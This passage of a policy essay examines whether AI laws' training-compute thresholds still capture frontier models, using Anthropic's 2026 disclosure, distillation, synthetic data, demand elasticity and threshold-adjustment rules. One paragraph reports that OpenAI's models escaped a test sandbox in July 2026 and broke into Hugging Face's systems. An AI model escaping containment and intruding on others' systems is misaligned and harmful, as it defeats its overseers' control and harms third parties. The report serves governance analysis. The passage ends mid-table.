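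Kaplan's claim is about the size of individual training runs. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company with few chips might therefore be unable to follow Anthropic even if each of Anthropic's runs is fairly small.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence so far that the critics are now right about the American threshold, because a leading company has advanced the state of the art with models that fall below it. Anthropic did not give enough detail to establish how far below the threshold these models fall, or how far this extends to the strongest models.

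### Which Claude models were below the line

"Most" refers to the number of models, so, as Nesov noted, the largest may still have exceeded 10^26 operations. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's models were, from smallest to largest, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The phrase "pushed the frontier" means that the models below the threshold were not all small and unremarkable, but it could refer to models that led for a few weeks early in the year.

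The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the November model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan confirmed that the November model, which has the lowest loss of the three, is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. If training it took more than 10^26 operations, the newest abilities are still appearing in models above the American threshold.

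Outsiders have tried to work out which models exceeded 10^26 operations. On the LessWrong thread that backslashN started on 5 December, Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models did, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He put Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that level. He had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 operations, using about 50,000 H100 chips, but after the disclosure he lowered the estimate to about 25,000 chips' worth.

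Training compute is hard to estimate partly because outsiders usually start from a company's chips, whose speed depends on the number format used. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, estimated about 10^27 operations for Mythos. It assumed a 300-megawatt cluster, equivalent to some 200,000 H100s, which can perform about 4 × 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10^27. An H100 works only about half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so if Anthropic trained with those, the total would be about 6 × 10^26. The laws count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so the format does not change how many operations a given model needs, but it doubles or halves an estimate based on chips and time.

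Nesov's figures allow a possible comparison between the American threshold and the strongest public models. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods developed since then are three times as efficient, repeating it would take 10^26 operations, exactly the threshold, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. After another threefold gain, repeating Fable 5.0 would take only about 3 × 10^25. On these assumptions, the threshold would still cover the first model to reach a new level, but within about a year developers could match that model with less compute than the threshold.

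Nesov used this arithmetic to answer backslashN's worry about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. He thought the damage to such agreements depended on how much compute the more dangerous abilities turn out to need. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, was less reassured about Plan A, one of the proposals backslashN had in mind. The commenter argued that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, partly because better algorithms now seem easier to find, so a pause could not last as long.

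On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the American threshold of 10^26. If he is right, a leading company could stay below the threshold, but Anthropic, the most efficient one, does not intend to do so with its next big model.

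### How ability escapes the count

Better algorithms are only part of the reason capable models fall below a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, so a total for the training run included nearly all the compute that made a model capable. Developers now get much of a model's ability from computing outside that run.

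In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI divides the compute into what is used to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs, and train the student. Policies typically count only the compute for training the student. DistilBERT, an early example distilled from Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta distilled the small and medium models in its Llama 4 family from a larger one, Behemoth. DeepSeek made its six small versions of R1 by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had written.

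Anthropic's statement may also reflect distillation, in which a company trains one very large teacher model and uses it to produce several cheaper models with far fewer operations. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos. If so, the Claude models below 10^26 operations depend on one above it, and Kaplan's forecast that a company could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 goes further than the 2026 record supports.

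Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. The student learns from this text, whereas in the form of distillation Epoch AI describes, it learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned partly from material written by GPT-4o, and producing its synthetic data took computing equal to about 25% of its pretraining budget, which Epoch AI considers unusually high. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to write practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and improve text written by people, and a simple total for the student's training run would leave out this computing.

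Developers sometimes collect synthetic data unintentionally. DeepSeek stated in its *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could not have measured the computing that OpenAI used to generate those answers.

Both the European and the American laws do count reinforcement learning, but they give each of its operations the same weight as one of pretraining. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On hard competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI believes that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

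Some of o1's advantage came from the extra inference it uses on each answer, so the comparison overstates the effect of training alone. The imbalance may also shrink. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used to teach models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. One more tenfold increase would have made the two equal, after which companies would not have had enough chips to sustain that pace. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of total training compute, the total should track ability better. But backslashN reports that, according to a clarification by McCandlish, the Anthropic figures already include reinforcement learning and other post-training. Even so, most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under 10^26.

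Developers also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" with much of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where their system won a gold medal. Building such a model can mean generating and assessing millions of answers. Epoch AI argues that the laws leave out this computing, although the reward model's quality largely determines what the main model learns.

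The largest omission is the experiments a company runs to find efficient methods. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with a small part going to the final training runs of its released models.

Leaving experiments out of the compute count makes sense because most do not produce a model that anyone could misuse, and a single experiment can contribute to many later models. Counting them would measure the size of a company's research effort, which a spending or revenue test does more simply.

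A count of training compute also excludes the tools around a finished model, as Hooker pointed out. Epoch AI cites the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which gives a Claude model access to files and external programs.

These changes make the problem harder than falling costs alone would. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that if only pretraining algorithms were improving, regulators could update the threshold from time to time. When the training process itself changes, regulators also have to decide which operations to count and how much weight to give each, and researchers do not yet know how the different kinds of compute combine to produce a model's capabilities.

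In 2025, Epoch AI still thought compute was useful for choosing which models to examine, partly because new abilities would probably keep appearing "at the top of compute spend". That may still be true of companies, since Anthropic is one of the largest users of AI chips, but the December disclosure makes it less reliable for individual training runs.

### What the European and Californian rules count

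The EU's rule is the broader of the two. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, define cumulative training compute as the computing used in activities meant to enhance a model's abilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow this approach and treat development after the start of a large pretraining run as part of the same model's life. Training a reward model would also count on a plain reading, so Epoch AI's complaint about reward models applies better to the American laws. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%.

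California's SB 53 uses a narrower list, set out in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page about the state's yearly review of the law. The law counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a company cannot lower its count by switching from one to the other. The definition does not mention synthetic data. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act take much the same approach.

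An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. A company has a teacher model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses a trillion parameters for each token. The teacher writes 5 trillion tokens of training text. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training on one takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to correct its parameters. Writing the text therefore takes 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12, or 10^25 operations. The company then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's 5 trillion, which takes another 6 × 10^24.

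Under the European rule, the student's total is 1.6 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold of 10^25. If California's count leaves out synthetic data, the total is 6 × 10^24, about 6% of that state's threshold. Neither total includes the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher, and the student would be much weaker without the teacher.

If the company had instead continued to train the teacher, both laws would count the new operations together with the old ones. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are both making new models this way, by further pretraining ones they have already released. A company that keeps training one model will eventually cross any fixed threshold, but it can restart the count from zero by passing the model's knowledge to a new one.

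The rules also differ when one company builds on another's model. In California, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computing. A start-up that downloads a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it lightly therefore does not appear to become a frontier developer.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which raised the model's score on competition mathematics sevenfold. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, and DeepSeek's own figures are lower. An outside company that did the same would not have taken on the duties of a model provider.

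### Which models each law would catch

The table applies the two thresholds to the models discussed above. For the European law, "yes" means the Commission would presume that the model poses systemic risk. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the European duties, so for some older models, "yes" does not mean that the company must comply today.

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
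|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Under 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Under 10^26, according to Anthropic; probably 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | About 3 × 10^24 for pretraining | No | No |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Fewer than GPT-4.5 | Almost certainly | Uncertain |
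| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26, many considerably fewer | Probably, for the larger ones | No |
| Claude Mythos and Fable (2026) | Guesses from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 | Yes | Probably |

The European threshold covers most of the leading American models but not the leading Chinese models of 2024 and 2025. The Chinese models still exceed the 10^23 operations at which the EU's lighter duties begin, and the Commission could designate one as posing systemic risk even though its training compute is below the higher threshold. California has no such power. According to the California Assembly's analysis, late changes to SB 53 excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's authority to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

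The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. DeepSeek's models fit that description reasonably well, but Anthropic's do not, because Anthropic is one of the largest companies and some of its models advanced the frontier.

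For now, the gap may affect Anthropic's individual models more than the company itself. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue is high enough that it must also publish a risk framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model that stayed below the threshold, however capable it was. If Kaplan's forecast came true for a new company that had never trained a model above the threshold, that company could lead the field and earn billions of dollars without becoming a frontier developer.

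Crossing the threshold does not guarantee much scrutiny. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. A lower threshold would not have changed this, because the reporting duty applies only to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

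Four months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations from a state review, including wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. The baseline standards would cover a model like DeepSeek-V3 or a small Claude without anyone counting its operations, though the state would still need a way to decide which models to test first.

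## Whether cheaper computing leads to more computing

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. Defenders of thresholds can cite that growth to argue that when a company needs fewer operations for a given result, it uses the savings for more ambitious projects, so the largest projects keep growing and continue to exceed a compute threshold. Economists have debated similar claims since the nineteenth century, beginning with coal.

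### Jevons's argument and its condition

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would have to pay more for its coal as other countries industrialised. More economical engines made steam power cheaper, so people put it to new uses and the country burned more coal than before. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* recounts the common view that better engines would solve the problem by letting industry get far more work out of the same amount of coal or less. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas".

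He also warned against ignoring that the better engine cost more to buy and maintain than a simple one. In a roughly similar way, methods that save operations in an AI training run can take a great many operations to discover.

Economists now speak of the Jevons effect (or the Jevons paradox) when total use of a resource rises because using it has become more efficient and so cheaper. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Suppose quantity varies as price to the power −ε. If the price falls by a factor of k, people buy k^ε times as much, and each unit costs 1/k of what it did, so:

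change in spending = k^ε × 1/k = k^(ε − 1)

After a tenfold fall in the price of computing, spending rises to about 1.6 times its old level if the price elasticity of demand is 1.2, stays the same if it is 1, and falls to about 0.6 of its old level if it is 0.8.

The effect on the number of operations depends on why the price fell. At an elasticity of 0.8, a tenfold price fall makes people ask for 6.3 times as many answers, and spending falls to 0.63 of its old level. If better algorithms lowered the price by cutting the operations per answer to a tenth, total operations also fall to 0.63 of their old level. If chips became ten times cheaper instead, the operations per answer stay the same, so total operations rise 6.3-fold. Better algorithms therefore raise total operations only when the elasticity is above 1, but cheaper chips raise them at any elasticity above zero.

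### Nadella's tweet and the economists' doubts

The idea entered the AI debate on 27 January 2025, when investors reacted to news that DeepSeek had built a strong model cheaply. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 13% in premarket trading and Microsoft's fell 3.8%. If good models needed so little computing, companies that made or rented out chips might have overbuilt. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered on social media that the Jevons paradox was at work again. "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket," he wrote.

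Economists were skeptical. The Economist ran an article titled *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*. *Coal, AI & Jevons*, from the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, explained that the Jevons paradox requires demand that responds strongly to price, and called the idea that demand for AI would grow by enough "at best, questionable". It added that cheap rivals might compete away the high profits investors expected from the technology companies, however much AI people used. DeepSeek was planning to charge less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude.

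Nadella's claim requires less than Jevons's, because use can soar while spending on computing falls, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.8. Nvidia's investors needed to know whether the elasticity was above 1, which nobody had measured by January 2025.

### Measured elasticities

Most of the published measurements use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models from many companies. The most careful study is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). Several companies often host the same openly available model at different prices, so the researchers could compare sales of nearly identical products. The comparison uses 32,539 observations, each recording how many tokens one host of one model processed on one day.

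A comparison across all the models gave an elasticity of 0.55. That figure understates the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more users. Comparing hosts of the same model gave an elasticity of 1.08. The researchers' preferred estimate, 1.11, comes from comparing hosts of the same model on the same day and adjusting for each host's usual popularity.

| Estimate from OpenRouter data | Elasticity | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
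|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, across models | 0.55 | 0.35 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, same model | 1.08 | 1.2 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, same model and day | 1.11 | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues take an elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against a Jevons effect, at least in the short run, even though a value above 1 would normally suggest a small one. When one host cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other hosts of the same model. That switching would not happen if AI got cheaper everywhere, and demand would grow only because people did more with AI. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower than 1.11, and the researchers think it is substantially lower. OpenRouter's software also inflates the figure by steering many requests to cheaper hosts without the user choosing them.

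The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. A tenfold price fall could halve spending at the low end of that interval or more than triple it at the high end.

Other analyses of the marketplace find a similarly modest response, including a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of use by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tunguz (2025), reporting on OpenRouter's data, notes that open models cost 10 to 100 times less than proprietary ones but held a steady share of about 22% to 25% of use, apart from a brief rise to 35% in mid-2025. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a newsletter post by whoisnnamdi, puts the elasticity at almost exactly 1 and finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in use within a given model. Lisk (2026), using data from August 2025 to February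 2026, describes a market split between open and proprietary models, which compete mostly within their own group.

These studies all draw on one marketplace, so they do not independently confirm one another. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, and they may respond to price differently from a bank with a yearly contract or a student with a ChatGPT subscription. The studies also can't settle the long-run effect of lower prices, because firms take time to decide what to use AI for. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that years of falling prices could greatly increase use even if a price cut changes little at first.

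Their data also suggest that customers used the savings to move to better models. The price of a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's users paid hardly changed during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens sent and $2 to $4 per million received. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on an index of ability in January and 0.44 in December. The best available model scored above 0.7, but nine in ten tokens still came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. Growth in use is therefore mostly growth in running mid-level models, which gives companies less reason to train larger ones than the total number of tokens suggests.

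### The growth in total computing

Spending on computing has grown far faster than these elasticities would imply. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. It was roughly $7 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI reports a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026, triple the 2025 budget.

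Capital spending has also grown at the cloud companies that build most of the data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that it had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025, and the plans Fortune listed in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. These totals include some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

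Use has at times grown even faster. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token traffic through OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March 2026, partly because of coding tools. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

Suppose the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, while spending triples or quadruples. If falling costs were the only cause of that growth, the formula gives an elasticity between about 1.5 and 1.9, well above any of the central estimates from OpenRouter. Either demand responds much more strongly over several years than it does from day to day, or something besides price is driving the growth.

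Cheaper AI is not the only reason total computing has grown. Zhu's price index did not fall between January and July 2026, so cheaper AI cannot explain why OpenRouter's traffic quadrupled in the first three months of the year. Models had become able to do work, such as long programming tasks, that earlier models could not do at any price. Investors have also paid for a great deal of computing in the hope of later sales. The aggregate record is therefore good evidence that total computing grows while AI gets cheaper, but weak evidence that falling prices cause the growth. A regulator who wants to know whether leading companies will keep spending does not need to know how much of the growth comes from falling prices, provided that the other causes last.

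### Total computing against the size of a single run

The laws count the operations used to train one model, and a company's total spending on computing is a poor guide to that number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion on running models for users and about $5 billion on research and development. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

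The largest item in that $500 million was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion, with a midpoint near $390 million on a logarithmic scale. The research total is also uncertain because it comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last three months of the year had to be projected. It also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years.

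Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern, and their figures are firmer because they had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million (about 12% without one video model) and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

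At the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for chip efficiency and price, a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $260 million. That is more than either Chinese company spent on all its research computing in the year they studied, while OpenAI's 2024 research budget would have paid for about 19 such runs.

Anthropic's spending follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. Half of the total would pay for 17 training runs at the American threshold, at $260 million each, although most of the company's 2026 models stayed below that threshold. These figures are consistent with Kaplan's remark that compute may still be the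 most important resource for AI research.

Some of that computing goes towards finding methods that save computing later. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how many operations it took to develop each one. Among the improvements that needed substantial resources, the number of operations doubled every year. Jevons's caution about the cost of the better engine applies quite closely here.

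The largest known training run grew 25-fold in 28 months, or about fourfold a year, from about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

Growth in the size of the largest runs may have slowed since Grok 4. If the leading runs of late 2026 take roughly 10^27 operations, as Sacks said when he objected to a lower threshold, they have only doubled in the 16 months since then. Fourfold yearly growth would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 by now. Over the same period, the leading companies' spending on computing kept tripling or quadrupling each year. Companies seldom publish the size of their runs, though, so there may be a larger one that outsiders don't know about.

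Larger training runs could return quickly. Epoch AI pointed out in its article on GPT-5 that a company whose stock of chips has outgrown its training runs could do a much larger one. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. However, serving customers takes the same chips. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, and that OpenAI scrapped its video model while it was short of computing. A company short of computing has a reason to keep its training runs small, so growing use of AI can hold down the training compute that legal thresholds measure.

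### Consequences for a fixed threshold

The Jevons formula also applies to a developer's own training runs, because better algorithms make effective compute cheaper. Suppose efficiency rises threefold a year and the developer's latest run took 10^26 operations. If its demand elasticity is 1.2, its runs grow by about a quarter each year and reach 1.9 × 10^26 after three years. If it is 0.8, they shrink by about a fifth each year and fall to 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold, although each model is still much more capable than the last. Cheaper chips and new investment make runs larger in both cases, and from 2023 to 2025 they were enough to make the largest runs grow fourfold a year.

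The evidence on spending supports the claim that leading AI companies put their savings from cheaper computing into larger projects, so a regulator watching the biggest spenders would probably see new abilities early. But those projects may not include training runs above a fixed number of operations, because a company can expand its experiments instead.

Reinvestment also does not stop others from reaching older abilities below the threshold. It may well help them, because the leaders' experiments show followers what works. Denain and Wu list several ways the knowledge spreads, including publications, rumours, and training on the outputs of a leading model. They cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. They expected followers to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs, since followers can skip much of the experimenting. MiniMax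 fits that prediction if its video model is counted, but Z.ai does not fit it, so the evidence from spending is weak.

*The Epoch Brief* reports that the best models with published parameters have lagged the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. Four months of warning may be useful to a government, but a compute threshold does not create that delay, and many of the models with published parameters fall below the threshold.

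The chips to train such models exist outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the total would still be under half if the laboratories inside Google and Meta were included. Epoch AI expects the leaders' share to rise, perhaps until their computing can grow only as fast as chip factories do.

Growth in total computing also pushes ordinary models over the thresholds. A company whose largest training run took 10^25 operations this year, and whose budget and chips let it triple that each year, will cross the American threshold in a little over two years without coming any closer to the frontier. Kumar and Manning's forecast that many more models will exceed the European threshold depends on this kind of growth.

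## Thresholds that are adjusted over time

A regulator who wants to adjust a threshold first has to decide what it should track. A threshold that tracks a particular ability has to fall, because developers need fewer operations to reach that ability each year, while one that tracks the leading developers has to rise as their largest training runs grow.

### Where each choice leads

Suppose two regulators both started in late 2023 from 10^26 operations, the number in President Biden's executive order. One lowered it by a factor of six each year, the central estimate of how fast efficiency rises among leading models. The other raised it fourfold each year, about as fast as the largest training runs were growing. After three years they would have:

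falling threshold = 10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 5 × 10^23

rising threshold = 10^26 × 4^3 ≈ 6 × 10^27

The gap between them widens 24-fold a year, so by late 2026 the two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 14,000.

Neither number would work well in 2026. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, estimates that the leading models took roughly 10^27 operations to train. On backslashN's LessWrong thread, Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for the company's next model, which has been postponed. The rising threshold is four times the larger of Nesov's guesses, so it would cover no model that anyone is known to have trained.

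Part of the reason is that 10^26 was about five times the training compute of GPT-4, the largest model on the market in October 2023. A threshold that starts above the largest models and rises as fast as they grow will stay above them. The largest runs also seem to have grown more slowly since mid-2025. Nesov had expected a frontier run in 2027 to take 6 × 10^27 operations, almost exactly the level of the rising threshold, but later cut his forecast to a quarter of that. A legislature that wrote a growth rate into law in 2023 would also have overestimated growth.

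The falling threshold would cover too many models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good laptop, took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the usual approximation and would exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations. If the threshold fell threefold a year instead of sixfold, it would be 3.7 × 10^24, just above the 3.3 × 10^24 used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The regulator's choice of efficiency estimate would then determine whether the law covered one of the best-known models of recent years.

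Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because an ability can become less dangerous with time. If a model that finds software flaws helps defenders at least as much as attackers, or if hospitals and power companies improve their security, regulators may have no reason to keep covering every model with that skill. They also argue that efficiency gains can justify raising the threshold. As university groups and start-ups gain abilities that only the largest companies once had, a low threshold would burden all of them.

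Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as tests show what the models above it can do. In 2024 they sorted models into three groups: those above the frontier, at 10^26 to 10^27 operations; those at the frontier, at 10^25 to 10^26; and those just below it, at 10^24 to 10^25. The executive order targeted the first group and the EU's AI Act the second. A regulator who wants to keep covering the same group has to change the threshold whenever the frontier moves.

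### Who may change the number

Most of the laws and bills that set a compute threshold also provide a way to change it. They differ in who can change it, how quickly, and in which direction.

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it continues to "reflect the state of the art", and names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, representing the member states, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

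The article does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while a threshold that reflects the state of the art would normally rise with the leading models. Heim and Koessler favour the second reading. The Act defines the relevant abilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, without fixing a date, so they think it refers to whichever models lead at the time.

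Biden's order gave a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult three other cabinet secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set 10^26 only as an interim figure until the secretary defined the technical conditions, which the secretary would then update "on a regular basis". In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

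An early draft of California's SB 1047, which was eventually vetoed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any later model expected to perform about as well on common tests. This tied the threshold to ability, so no one had to calculate how quickly efficiency was improving. Critics asked which tests would count and what "about as well" meant, and later drafts dropped the clause. The final version would have had the state's Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from January 2027.

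SB 53, the narrower law that replaced it, leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this report replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

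The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would allow thresholds to be raised but not lowered. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "by regulation increase" the compute threshold, or the revenue and spending thresholds that sort developers by size. The bill would require a review at least every two years, a published explanation of each decision, and at least 180 days between a final rule and its effective date. A new threshold would apply only to duties that arise after that date.

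Under the bill, the Under Secretary must choose thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If evidence showed that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, these criteria would call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged. States could not regulate those models themselves, because the bill would bar them from regulating in the same area.

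Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the most restrictive arrangement in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit any model above 10^26 operations to Department of Energy tests before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of a covered model, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Because a joint resolution passes both houses and goes to the president like a bill, the clause adds little to Congress's existing power to amend its own laws. The senators had a stronger reason than most to keep the decision for Congress, since a company could not release a model above the threshold without going through the program.

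| Law or bill | Who could change the number | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Either | When necessary; three to six months for objections |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Either | Regular updates, no fixed interval |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Either | From January 2027 |
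| California SB 53 | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Either | Yearly advice from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years; 180 days' notice |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (pending) | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy | Either | Whenever Congress passes a joint resolution |

As far as the public record shows, no regulator has changed a compute threshold. The European threshold is still 10^25, and the American one is still the interim figure set in October 2023. California's first yearly report is due by 1 January 2027. The baseline standards that the state's review recommended in November 2026 would make the threshold less important without changing it.

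### Thresholds that move by themselves

A legislature can avoid the wait for a regulator by writing a formula into the law. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold set at one order of magnitude below the largest training run so far:

threshold = 0.1 × operations in the largest run

They would still let regulators override the result, because a formula cannot take account of what tests reveal about risk.

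The same comparison shows how far the existing thresholds have moved relative to the frontier. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok-3, and Sacks's figure for late 2026.

| Date | Largest known run | 10^26 as a share of it | 10^25 as a share of it | Threshold under a one-tenth rule |
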